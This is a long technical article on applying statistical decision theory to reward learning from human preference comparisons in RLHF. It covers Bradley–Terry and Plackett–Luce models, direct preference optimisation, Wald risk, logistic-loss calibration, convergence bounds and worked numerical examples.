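# Statistical decision theory in the design of reward learning from human preference rankings

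## Comparisons, reward models and the language of loss and risk

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to collect more of a reward, a number that a designer defines in advance. In a game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a news summary or a medical answer, so in RLHF people compare outputs and an algorithm infers a reward from their comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Researchers used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before text.

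Statistical decision theory evaluates methods of analysis by the losses their mistakes cause. Abraham Wald introduced it in a 1939 paper and set it out in full in a 1950 book, as *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020) recounts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the theory applies to the step that turns comparisons into a reward. The designer of that step has to choose what to minimise, how to use rankings, how far to trust the labels and which comparisons to pay for. Decision theory provides a way to state how bad a wrong choice would be.

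### From comparisons to a policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Seen this way, the model is a *policy*, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still treats the earlier paper's sequence of steps as the standard one.

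OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the *reference policy*, the starting point for preference training. Contractors then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a *reward model* to these judgements, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each prompt and response a single number. Finally, the team trained the policy to produce responses with a high reward on 31,000 prompts, without human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

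One practical reason to ask for comparisons is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues point out. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, also cite a long line of psychological work in which people assign numerical scores inconsistently but make relative judgements rather well. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). According to Kaufmann and colleagues, keeping the reward model separate from the policy lets engineers fit it with ordinary supervised learning, test it in isolation, and then use it on prompts that no person has labelled.

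The last step needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people judged, and a policy that moves far from them may find responses that score well and are bad (overoptimisation). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

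The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those responses. It is zero when the policy equals the reference policy and grows as the policy moves away from it. The number $\beta>0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

### Two models of how people judge

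To fit a reward to comparisons one needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each response has a reward, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form, in which $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731 and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. The model thus allows people to contradict one another, or themselves, and predicts more frequent contradictions when the two responses have closer rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, without claiming that human values really are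 single numbers.

For a ranking of $K$ responses the corresponding assumption is the *Plackett–Luce model*. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, state it as a product. If $y_{(1)}$ is the response in first place, $y_{(2)}$ the one in second place and so on, then

$$P\big(y_{(1)}\succ y_{(2)}\succ\dots\succ y_{(K)}\mid x\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_{(j)})}}.$$

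A person ranking $K$ responses can be modeled as picking one as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, removing it, and picking again from the rest. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the response with reward 2 comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)=0.665$. The response with reward 1 then beats the last one with probability 0.731, so the correct order has probability 0.486. With $K=2$, the product of the choice probabilities reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

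Both formulas determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If a number $c(x)$ is added to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, a factor $e^{c(x)}$ appears in the numerator and denominator of each fraction and cancels, so the probabilities do not change. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore predict the same judgements as rewards of 101 and 100, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent and prove that they also lead to the same optimal policy under the penalised objective, because $c(x)$ changes the value of every policy by the same amount on a given prompt. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for training, but it means that a score of 5 on one prompt and a score of 3 on another do not show which answer is better unless someone adds a convention, such as an average reward of zero for each prompt. Comparisons do determine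 the scale of the reward, since doubling all the gaps would change a preference probability of 0.731 to 0.881, a difference that data can detect.

### Direct preference optimisation

This freedom to shift the reward prompt by prompt is what makes *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) possible. DPO merges the last two steps of RLHF, fitting the reward and training the policy, into one. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

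$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy, in other words, is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply for a language model, since it is a sum over all possible texts. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

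$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the troublesome term depends only on the prompt. It vanishes from every difference of rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model contains nothing else. One can therefore treat $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward and choose the policy under which the observed comparisons are most probable. If $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other, the loss for one comparison is

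$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO needs no separate reward model, and its training loop does not need to generate text. Rafailov and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, its form of the reward can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce models can. However, DPO keeps the longer procedure's assumption about human judgement, which Liu and colleagues consider its main inheritance from that procedure.

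### Wald's decision problem

Wald's theory begins with a list of possible *states* of the world, a set of *actions*, and a *loss* $L(s,d)$, the cost of action $d$ when the true state is $s$. The decision maker does not know the state but sees data whose distribution depends on it. A *rule* $\delta$ is a function from data to actions, and its *risk* in state $s$ is its expected loss over the datasets that might have turned up:

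$$R(s,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[L(s,\delta(\text{data}))\big].$$

In reward learning, the unknown state is people's true preferences, meaning how often they would choose one response over another for each prompt and pair of responses. The data are the comparisons. The action is a reward model, or a policy if training continues that far, and the rule is the whole training algorithm. Wald evaluates the rule before any data arrive. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the rule's output is random at that stage and becomes fixed only once the sample is observed.

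If one rule has a risk no higher than another's in every state, and lower in some, the worse rule is *inadmissible* and can be discarded. Choosing among the remaining rules is harder because each has lower risk in some states. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, report no consensus on how to choose. A *minimax rule* has the smallest worst-case risk. A *Bayes rule* has the smallest average risk, weighted by a *prior*, the probability the decision maker assigns to each state. Suppose that annotators label carefully in state A, that many of their labels are wrong in state B, and that two training algorithms have the following risks.

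| | Risk in state A | Risk in state B | Worst case | Average with prior 0.8 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The minimax choice is rule 2, because its worst-case risk is 0.25, compared with 0.40 for rule 1. Under the prior, rule 1 is better because its average risk is $0.8\times0.10+0.2\times0.40=0.16$, compared with $0.8\times0.20+0.2\times0.25=0.21$ for rule 2. Both rules are admissible. Their average risks are equal, at 0.22, when the prior probability of state A, careful labelling, is 0.6. Someone who trusts a prior above 0.6 should therefore choose rule 1, while someone with no usable prior has a reason to choose rule 2. Wald thought minimax reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

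The statistician Leonard Savage found minimax too conservative. In 1951 he proposed subtracting the loss of the best available action in each state of nature, then minimising the largest remainder. For policies, this criterion often coincides with minimax because the natural loss is *policy regret*, the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the policy obtained. The best policy for each state has zero regret in that state, so there is nothing to subtract.

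Manski and Tetenov object to the scheme's reliance on mean loss. An algorithm that almost always yields a good policy but occasionally a terrible one can have the same risk as an algorithm that is always mediocre, so they propose looking at quantiles of the loss as well. The objection seems fair for systems with many users, though nearly all the theory of reward learning uses means or bounds that hold with high probability. The list of states deserves as much suspicion. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) calls it subjective, and a designer who lists only preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model gets guarantees only for those preferences.

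### Prediction, reward and policy

Everything above depends on the loss, and reward learning uses at least three. A designer may want to predict the next judgement, recover the true reward, or obtain a good policy. These aims can differ even for a single pair of responses.

Let the true rewards be 1 and 0. A person then prefers the better response with probability 0.731. Someone who always bets on the better response is wrong 26.9% of the time, and nobody can do better, because the remaining errors come from the people who judge. So the lowest possible *error rate* is 0.269. The *logistic loss* instead scores the predicted probability. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by a gap $u$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$, which is small when the model was confidently right and large when it was confidently wrong. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted gap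 is exactly 1, and there it equals

$$-0.731\log 0.731-0.269\log 0.269=0.582.$$

A reward model that predicts a gap of 0.1 and one that predicts a gap of 5 both put the right response ahead, so both have the lowest possible error rate, 0.269. Their logistic risks, however, are 0.671 and 1.351. The second model is so overconfident that it does worse than predicting even odds, which has a risk of $\log 2=0.693$.

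A *greedy* policy, which always gives the response with the highest reward, is correct under both reward models. The penalised objective produces different policies for the two models, even though they predict choices equally accurately. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the true reward leads to a policy that gives the better response 88% of the time. The model with a reward gap of 0.1 leads to 55%, and the model with a gap of 5 leads to more than 99.99%.

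With DPO, a policy can also predict preferences correctly without generating better responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO's implicit prediction for a pair is correct when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.10, and the trained policy gives the preferred one 0.05 and the other 0.01. The ratio has risen from 1 to 5, so the pair counts as correct, but both responses have become less likely, and all other responses, which may be better or worse, now have a total probability of 0.94. Wills and colleagues therefore do not treat preference accuracy as a measure of the quality of what the model writes.

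A large dataset can also lack the comparisons that matter. *Coverage* means how well the comparisons inform the rewards of the responses that a good policy would give. Suppose response A has true reward 1, and B and C have true reward 0. If the dataset compares only B with C, no algorithm can learn from it that A is best. Some algorithms can still fail when coverage is adequate. Suppose the dataset instead has thousands of comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the reward that makes the observed judgements most probable. If the annotator prefers C to A, which happens with probability 0.269, raising the fitted reward of C always makes the judgements more probable, so maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward the designer permits. A greedy policy then answers with C. Averaged over both possible judgements of A against C, the policy's expected regret is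 about 0.27, and another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features of the response. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the maximum-likelihood reward shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ when measured in the directions that the data inform. But in some problems that satisfy a coverage assumption, the greedy policy built on that reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

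### Surrogate losses and the sources of excess risk

In practice, a designer who cares about the error rate minimises an easier loss in its place. The error on one comparison is either 0 or 1, so a small change in the reward model usually leaves it unchanged and gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Duchi and colleagues describe minimising the error rate directly as computationally intractable. The loss the designer cares about is called the *target loss*, and the substitute is the *surrogate loss*. The logistic loss is a convenient surrogate because it is smooth and convex in the predicted gap.

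Risk has a slightly different meaning in machine learning than in Wald's theory, where it is the loss averaged over the datasets one might have collected. In machine learning, the risk of a fitted reward model is its expected loss on a fresh comparison, and averaging this loss over datasets gives Wald's risk. *Excess risk* is the fitted model's risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor could have. Machine learning researchers often call this lowest risk the Bayes risk, a term that in Wald's theory means the average of risk over a prior. In the example, the reward model with a gap of 0.1 has an excess logistic risk of $0.671-0.582=0.089$ and an excess error rate of zero.

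A surrogate loss is *Fisher consistent* for a target loss if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the target risk to its minimum. A *calibration bound* is an inequality that makes this quantitative by limiting the excess target risk when the surrogate risk is close to, but not at, its minimum.

Nobody can compute the true risk either, since it depends on the unknown preferences. *Empirical risk minimisation* replaces it with the average over the $n$ comparisons in hand:

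$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+e^{-(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i}))}\Big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the same as maximum likelihood, because each term is the negative log probability of one observed judgement.

The result will have some excess risk. For DPO with a neural network whose scores are clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, Wills and colleagues bound this risk by a sum of terms with separate causes. One cause is *misspecification*, which means that the true preference probabilities lie outside the family being fitted. Bradley–Terry has an exact test for this. The *log-odds* of a preference with probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, and under Bradley–Terry they equal the difference of two rewards. For any three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore sum to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.731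 and B to C with probability 0.731, so that the log-odds are 1 each. Bradley–Terry then requires them to prefer A to C with probability 0.881. If the real figure is 0.6, the sum is $1+1-0.405=1.595$ and no reward function fits, even though the preferences are consistently ordered. Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples and call the result the triangle-curl. The excess logistic risk of the best reward function due to misspecification is at most one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl. If the responses in each comparison are drawn independently and uniformly from A, B and C, this bound is 0.024. That is small compared with the floor in the earlier example, but a larger model or more data would not remove the excess risk from misspecification.

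*Limited model capacity* is a separate cause of error, because the best reward function may be too intricate for the network to represent. This part of the bound falls towards zero as the network gets deeper and wider. The remaining part comes from *finite data*, since the average loss over $n$ comparisons differs from the true risk and a flexible network can fit chance patterns in the sample. Here the bound has one term for the network's flexibility and another that depends on the range of the scores and falls as $1/\sqrt n$. With scores between $-2$ and 2, 33,000 independent comparisons and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.06, more than twice the error from misspecification just computed. Bounds of this kind hold for the worst case and are usually loose, so they are a better guide to what drives the error than to its size. Extra capacity reduces the approximation error but can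 increase the error from finite data, and Wills and colleagues leave open which network size best balances the two.

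## Fitting a reward to pairs with the logistic loss

Most reward models are trained with the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Lambert derives this loss in *Reward Modeling* from the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. The probability of a set of independent judgements is a product of factors $\sigma(u)$, and its negative logarithm is the sum of these losses.

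As Lambert points out, the logarithm of each predicted probability has to be taken before averaging. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.731 and the model predicts a probability $q$. The average probability that the model gives to the observed judgement is $0.731q+0.269(1-q)$, which keeps rising until $q=1$. Maximising this average would give a model that is certain of every majority preference. The average log probability, $0.731\log q+0.269\log(1-q)$, is highest at $q=0.731$.

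During training, each comparison pushes its own reward gap $u$ upwards. The strength of the push is the size of the loss's slope, $1-\sigma(u)$, which is the probability that the model gave to the opposite judgement. The push is 0.047 if the model puts the preferred response ahead by 3, and 0.953 if it puts that response behind by 3. Training therefore concentrates on the comparisons where the model disagrees with the annotator, including those the annotator got wrong.

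### The log-odds of preference

Consider one pair of responses, and let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer the first. The expected loss of a predicted gap $u$ is

$$\varphi_p(u)=p\log(1+e^{-u})+(1-p)\log(1+e^{u}),\qquad \varphi_p'(u)=\sigma(u)-p.$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(u)=p$, so $u=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the log-odds of the preference. The second derivative, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, is positive everywhere, so there is no other minimum. This calculation does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so a predictor that can assign any number to any pair will recover the log-odds of every pair, whatever people's preferences are.

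The log-odds are positive exactly when $p$ is above one half, so a predictor that minimises the logistic risk picks the majority's choice on every pair. No predictor has a lower error rate, so the logistic loss is Fisher consistent. Wills and colleagues state this result for DPO.

When people are unanimous, $p$ is 0 or 1 and the loss has no finite minimiser, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. A dataset with a single judgement for each pair looks unanimous everywhere, even if people would disagree, so a flexible network can keep lowering its training loss by widening the gaps. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

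### From excess risk to lost accuracy

No trained model reaches the minimum exactly, so a designer needs to know how much accuracy a remaining excess risk can cost. Let the accuracy of a predictor $f$ be the probability that it picks the response that a person prefers, with half credit for a tie. Wills and colleagues give the calibration bound

$$\text{best accuracy}-\text{accuracy}(f)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\text{excess logistic risk}(f)}.$$

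An excess risk of 0.02 thus allows a loss of accuracy of up to $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$.

The proof starts with a single pair, where $q=\sigma(u)$ is the predicted probability. The excess logistic risk on that pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and one that lands heads with probability $q$. If $p$ and $q$ are on the same side of one half, the predictor picks the majority's choice and loses no accuracy. If they are on opposite sides, it loses $2|p-\tfrac12|$, which is at most $2|p-q|$ because one half lies between $p$ and $q$. Pinsker's inequality gives $|p-q|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the accuracy loss on the pair is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The inequality still holds after averaging over pairs because the square root is concave, which makes the average of the roots no larger than the root of the average.

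The bound is almost exact in its worst case. Suppose that on every pair 60% of people prefer the first response, while the model scores the second slightly higher. The excess risk is then 0.020, and the model loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in accuracy. When preferences are more lopsided, the same excess risk allows a smaller loss of accuracy, because each wrong prediction adds much more logistic risk. If at least 70% of people preferred the same response on every pair, the same steps would limit the accuracy loss to the excess risk divided by 0.2. An excess risk of 0.02 would then mean a loss of at most 0.1.

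Designers can measure the logistic risk on held-out comparisons but not its excess over the lowest possible risk, which depends on how much people disagree. If the lowest possible risk is 0.582, as for the pair with rewards 1 and 0 in the previous section, a held-out loss of 0.602 means an excess of 0.02. If the lowest possible risk is 0.5, the excess is 0.102 and the limit on lost accuracy rises to 0.45. A low held-out loss is encouraging, but designers cannot use the bound to guarantee that little accuracy is lost unless someone has also estimated the disagreement, for instance by collecting repeated judgements of the same pairs.

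Wills and colleagues describe these results as standard consequences of work from the early 2000s on surrogate losses for classification, and present their own contribution as the application to DPO.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

As the previous section showed, no reward function can match the log-odds of every pair when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify the reward that the loss recovers in that case. Apart from a constant and a positive factor, neither of which depends on the reward, the expected logistic loss equals

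$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the true preference probability for the pair and the average runs over prompts and pairs in proportion to how often they occur in the data. Minimising the loss is a Kullback–Leibler *projection*. It finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, and closeness on frequently compared pairs counts for more.

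A small example shows how much the projection can change. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.51, B to C with probability 0.9 and A to C with probability 0.6, and the dataset has equal numbers of comparisons of the three pairs. A majority prefers A to each of the others. At the minimum of the loss, each response's expected number of wins under the fitted model equals its number of wins in the data. Per round of three comparisons, A wins $0.51+0.6=1.11$ times and B wins $0.49+0.9=1.39$ times. B must therefore get the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that people prefer B to A 60% of the time. The fit puts A first only if the dataset instead has more than 15 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair.

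Fisher consistency does not rule this out, because it concerns predictors that can assign any number to any pair. Accuracy falls by only 0.02 on a third of the comparisons. But a greedy policy would switch its answer from A to B because of which pairs the designer chose to compare.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection on synthetic data with 16 items and a two-layer network. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward function fitted them but the projection stayed the same. The fitted reward approached the projection as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, with the root-mean-square distance falling from 0.25 to 0.07. A gap remained between the predicted probabilities and the actual preferences. The average error fell only from 0.10 to 0.07, compared with a fall from 0.07 to 0.03 for the unaltered preferences.

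They also describe a kind of data that always fits. Suppose that for each prompt the winning responses come from one distribution, $p_+$, and the losing responses come independently from another, $p_-$. The resulting preferences then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with reward

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

To see why, let A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the winners and 20%, 30% and 50% of the losers. The record "A beat B" has probability $0.5\times0.3=0.15$ and "B beat A" has probability $0.3\times0.2=0.06$, so A wins 71.4% of their meetings. Each item's reward is the logarithm of its share of the winners divided by its share of the losers, which gives $\log 2.5=0.916$ for A and $\log 1=0$ for B. The logistic model then predicts the same win rate, since $\sigma(0.916-0)=0.714$. This works for every pair because the odds that one item beats another are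 always the first item's ratio divided by the second's. The reward implicit in DPO is also the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities.

A designer can produce such data by taking the winners from a good generator of responses and the losers from a bad one. A reward that fits these pairs perfectly describes how the two generators differ. If the good generator also writes longer answers, longer answers get a higher reward, whether or not anybody prefers them.

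Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence between winning and losing responses as a diagnostic. A strong violation, such as winners that someone produced by editing the losers, is a reason to doubt the Bradley–Terry model and look more closely, but dependence does not establish misspecification. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, their theorem guarantees only that some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preferences. The actual data need not be independent. In the ordinary procedure, for example, a model generates two responses and a person picks one. A poor winner suggests that the loser was poorer still, so the two are dependent, yet the preferences can follow Bradley–Terry perfectly.

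### How fast a linear reward converges

If the Bradley–Terry model does hold, the remaining question is how many comparisons it takes to learn the reward. Zhu and colleagues answer it for rewards of the form $r(x,y)=\theta^{\star}\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of a prompt and response and $\theta^{\star}$ contains their true weights. With $n$ comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

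$$\big\|\hat\theta-\theta^{\star}\big\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}n}+\lambda B^{2}}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ in the norm on the left of the bound is the average of $(\phi_1-\phi_0)(\phi_1-\phi_0)^{\top}$ over the comparisons, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_0$ are the features of the two responses. For any vector of errors $v$, the squared norm $v^{\top}\Sigma v$ is therefore the average of $\big(v\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_0)\big)^2$, the squared error in the predicted reward gap. When $\lambda=0$, the bound limits the root-mean-square error of the predicted gaps on the pairs that people compared.

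The norm gives no weight to features that never differ within a pair. If every comparison is between two English answers, the reward for writing in English could be very wrong without changing the norm. Setting $\lambda>0$ gives every direction a little weight, but it also introduces the term $\lambda B^2$ into the error bound, where $B$ is the largest length allowed for the weight vector. Zhu and colleagues show that $\lambda$ can be zero when the comparisons provide information about every direction in which the weights can vary.

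The error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. Zhu and colleagues note that no method can improve on this rate in general.

The constant $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, every reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, and

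$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}.$$

This is the slope of the logistic function at $LB$. It shrinks exponentially as the range grows, because a comparison between a very good and a very bad response nearly always has the same outcome, so it carries little information about the size of the reward gap. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises the preference probability from 0.5 to 0.731, while widening it from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998.

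Zhu and colleagues use $2LB$ in the exponents in their theorem on rankings split into pairs. This is the safer choice because two such rewards can differ by as much as $2LB$. If the rewards lie between −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the number of comparisons needed for the same bound rises about 19-fold with $LB$ and about 1,800-fold with $2LB$.

With $d=4{,}000$ features, 33,000 comparisons, 95% confidence, rewards between −1 and 1 and the safer constant, the right-hand side of the bound is $3.3\,C$ at $\lambda=0$. These rewards differ by at most 2, so the bound is uninformative unless the unspecified constant $C$ is well below 1. Zhu and colleagues also assume fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of the reward model, but OpenAI also trained the features of InstructGPT's reward model.

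Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to this line of analysis in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They argue that data rarely cover a high-dimensional feature space well enough for the reward weights to converge, and that the usual theory wrongly treats policy training as exact maximisation. Their own bound on policy regret also falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is here the number of prompts, and it covers gradient-based training. But it assumes that the true rewards are available, so it does not show how well comparisons determine a reward.

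### Fitting the policy directly

DPO uses the same logistic loss but replaces the reward with the policy's log-probability ratio. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, it has the same solution as fitting a reward first. The two methods differ when data are limited or when the family of rewards or policies is too small to contain the true one.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two with limited data. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a reward that is linear in $d_R$ features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to the normalising constant. They also assume that a perfect optimiser solves every training problem. Leaving out logarithms and factors for coverage, they bound the policy regret by

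$$\underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sqrt{d_R/n}}_{\text{reward first}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

The first term accounts for the reward lost to the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the policy with the highest true reward. A designer who fits a reward first can remove this loss by shrinking $\beta$ towards zero, at least in this theory. With DPO, shrinking $\beta$ increases the second term, because $\beta$ also sets the scale of the reward that DPO fits. With $d_P=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and a divergence of 1, the DPO bound is $0.1+0.1=0.2$ at $\beta=0.1$, but about 1 at both $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.01$.

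The best $\beta$ for DPO is of the order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives regret of the same order. At that setting, the two methods learn at the same rate in $n$, but the error of reward fitting depends on the reward dimension and that of DPO on the policy dimension $d_P$. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the estimation error is about 0.01 for reward fitting and 0.1 for DPO. Nika and colleagues concede that the two dimensions may be similar when the policy gives a single response to each prompt. They expect a larger difference in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

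The comparison changes when the true reward is not linear. If the best linear reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, reward fitting incurs an extra regret of up to $2\varepsilon$ that more data cannot remove. For DPO, Nika and colleagues show that the extra term also has a bound proportional to $\beta$, which can shrink as the data grows. But they assume that the policy family still contains the best penalised policy, even though the reward family no longer contains the true reward.

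### When the policy family is too small

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the opposite case. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses. The rewards that DPO can express, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for policies $\pi$ that the model can represent, therefore form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO projects the true reward onto this surface, using the same weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence as in Pukdee and colleagues' result. The projection can go wrong even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited.

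The example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has probability one third. Lowering $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely. A has a higher reward than B, so $\theta$ should fall.

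DPO's implicit reward gap between B and C is $\beta\theta$, and the true gap is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO therefore raises $\theta$ to about $1/\beta$. The implicit gap between A and C is then −1 instead of 2, and too few comparisons involve A to correct it. With $\beta=1$, the outcomes are as follows.

| Method and data | $\theta$ | Probability of A | Expected reward |
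|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons of B with C | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons of A with B | −0.5 | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| True reward first, then the policy | −1.0 | 0.67 | 2.42 |

In the second row, training has made the best response less likely and the policy worse than before. The dataset need not be extreme for $\theta$ to move in the wrong direction, since it rises once there are more than about 3.65 times as many comparisons of B with C as of each other pair. This happens even though the reference policy gives every response the same probability and so provides coverage in the usual sense.

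AuxDPO, the remedy of Gopalan and colleagues, uses the fact that a restricted policy can respond to only part of the reward. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B does not change the best small step in $\theta$, because such a step only moves probability between A and B. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to the score of each response in the training data, and a penalty keeps these additions close to ones that the policy cannot respond to. Here, adding 1.5 to both A and B accounts for both beating C. All three gaps then fit exactly at $\theta=-0.5/\beta$, whatever the mix of comparisons.

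For $\beta=1$, this gives an expected reward of 2.20, less than the 2.42 from using the true reward. The argument relies on a linear approximation around the reference policy, which is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy changes little.

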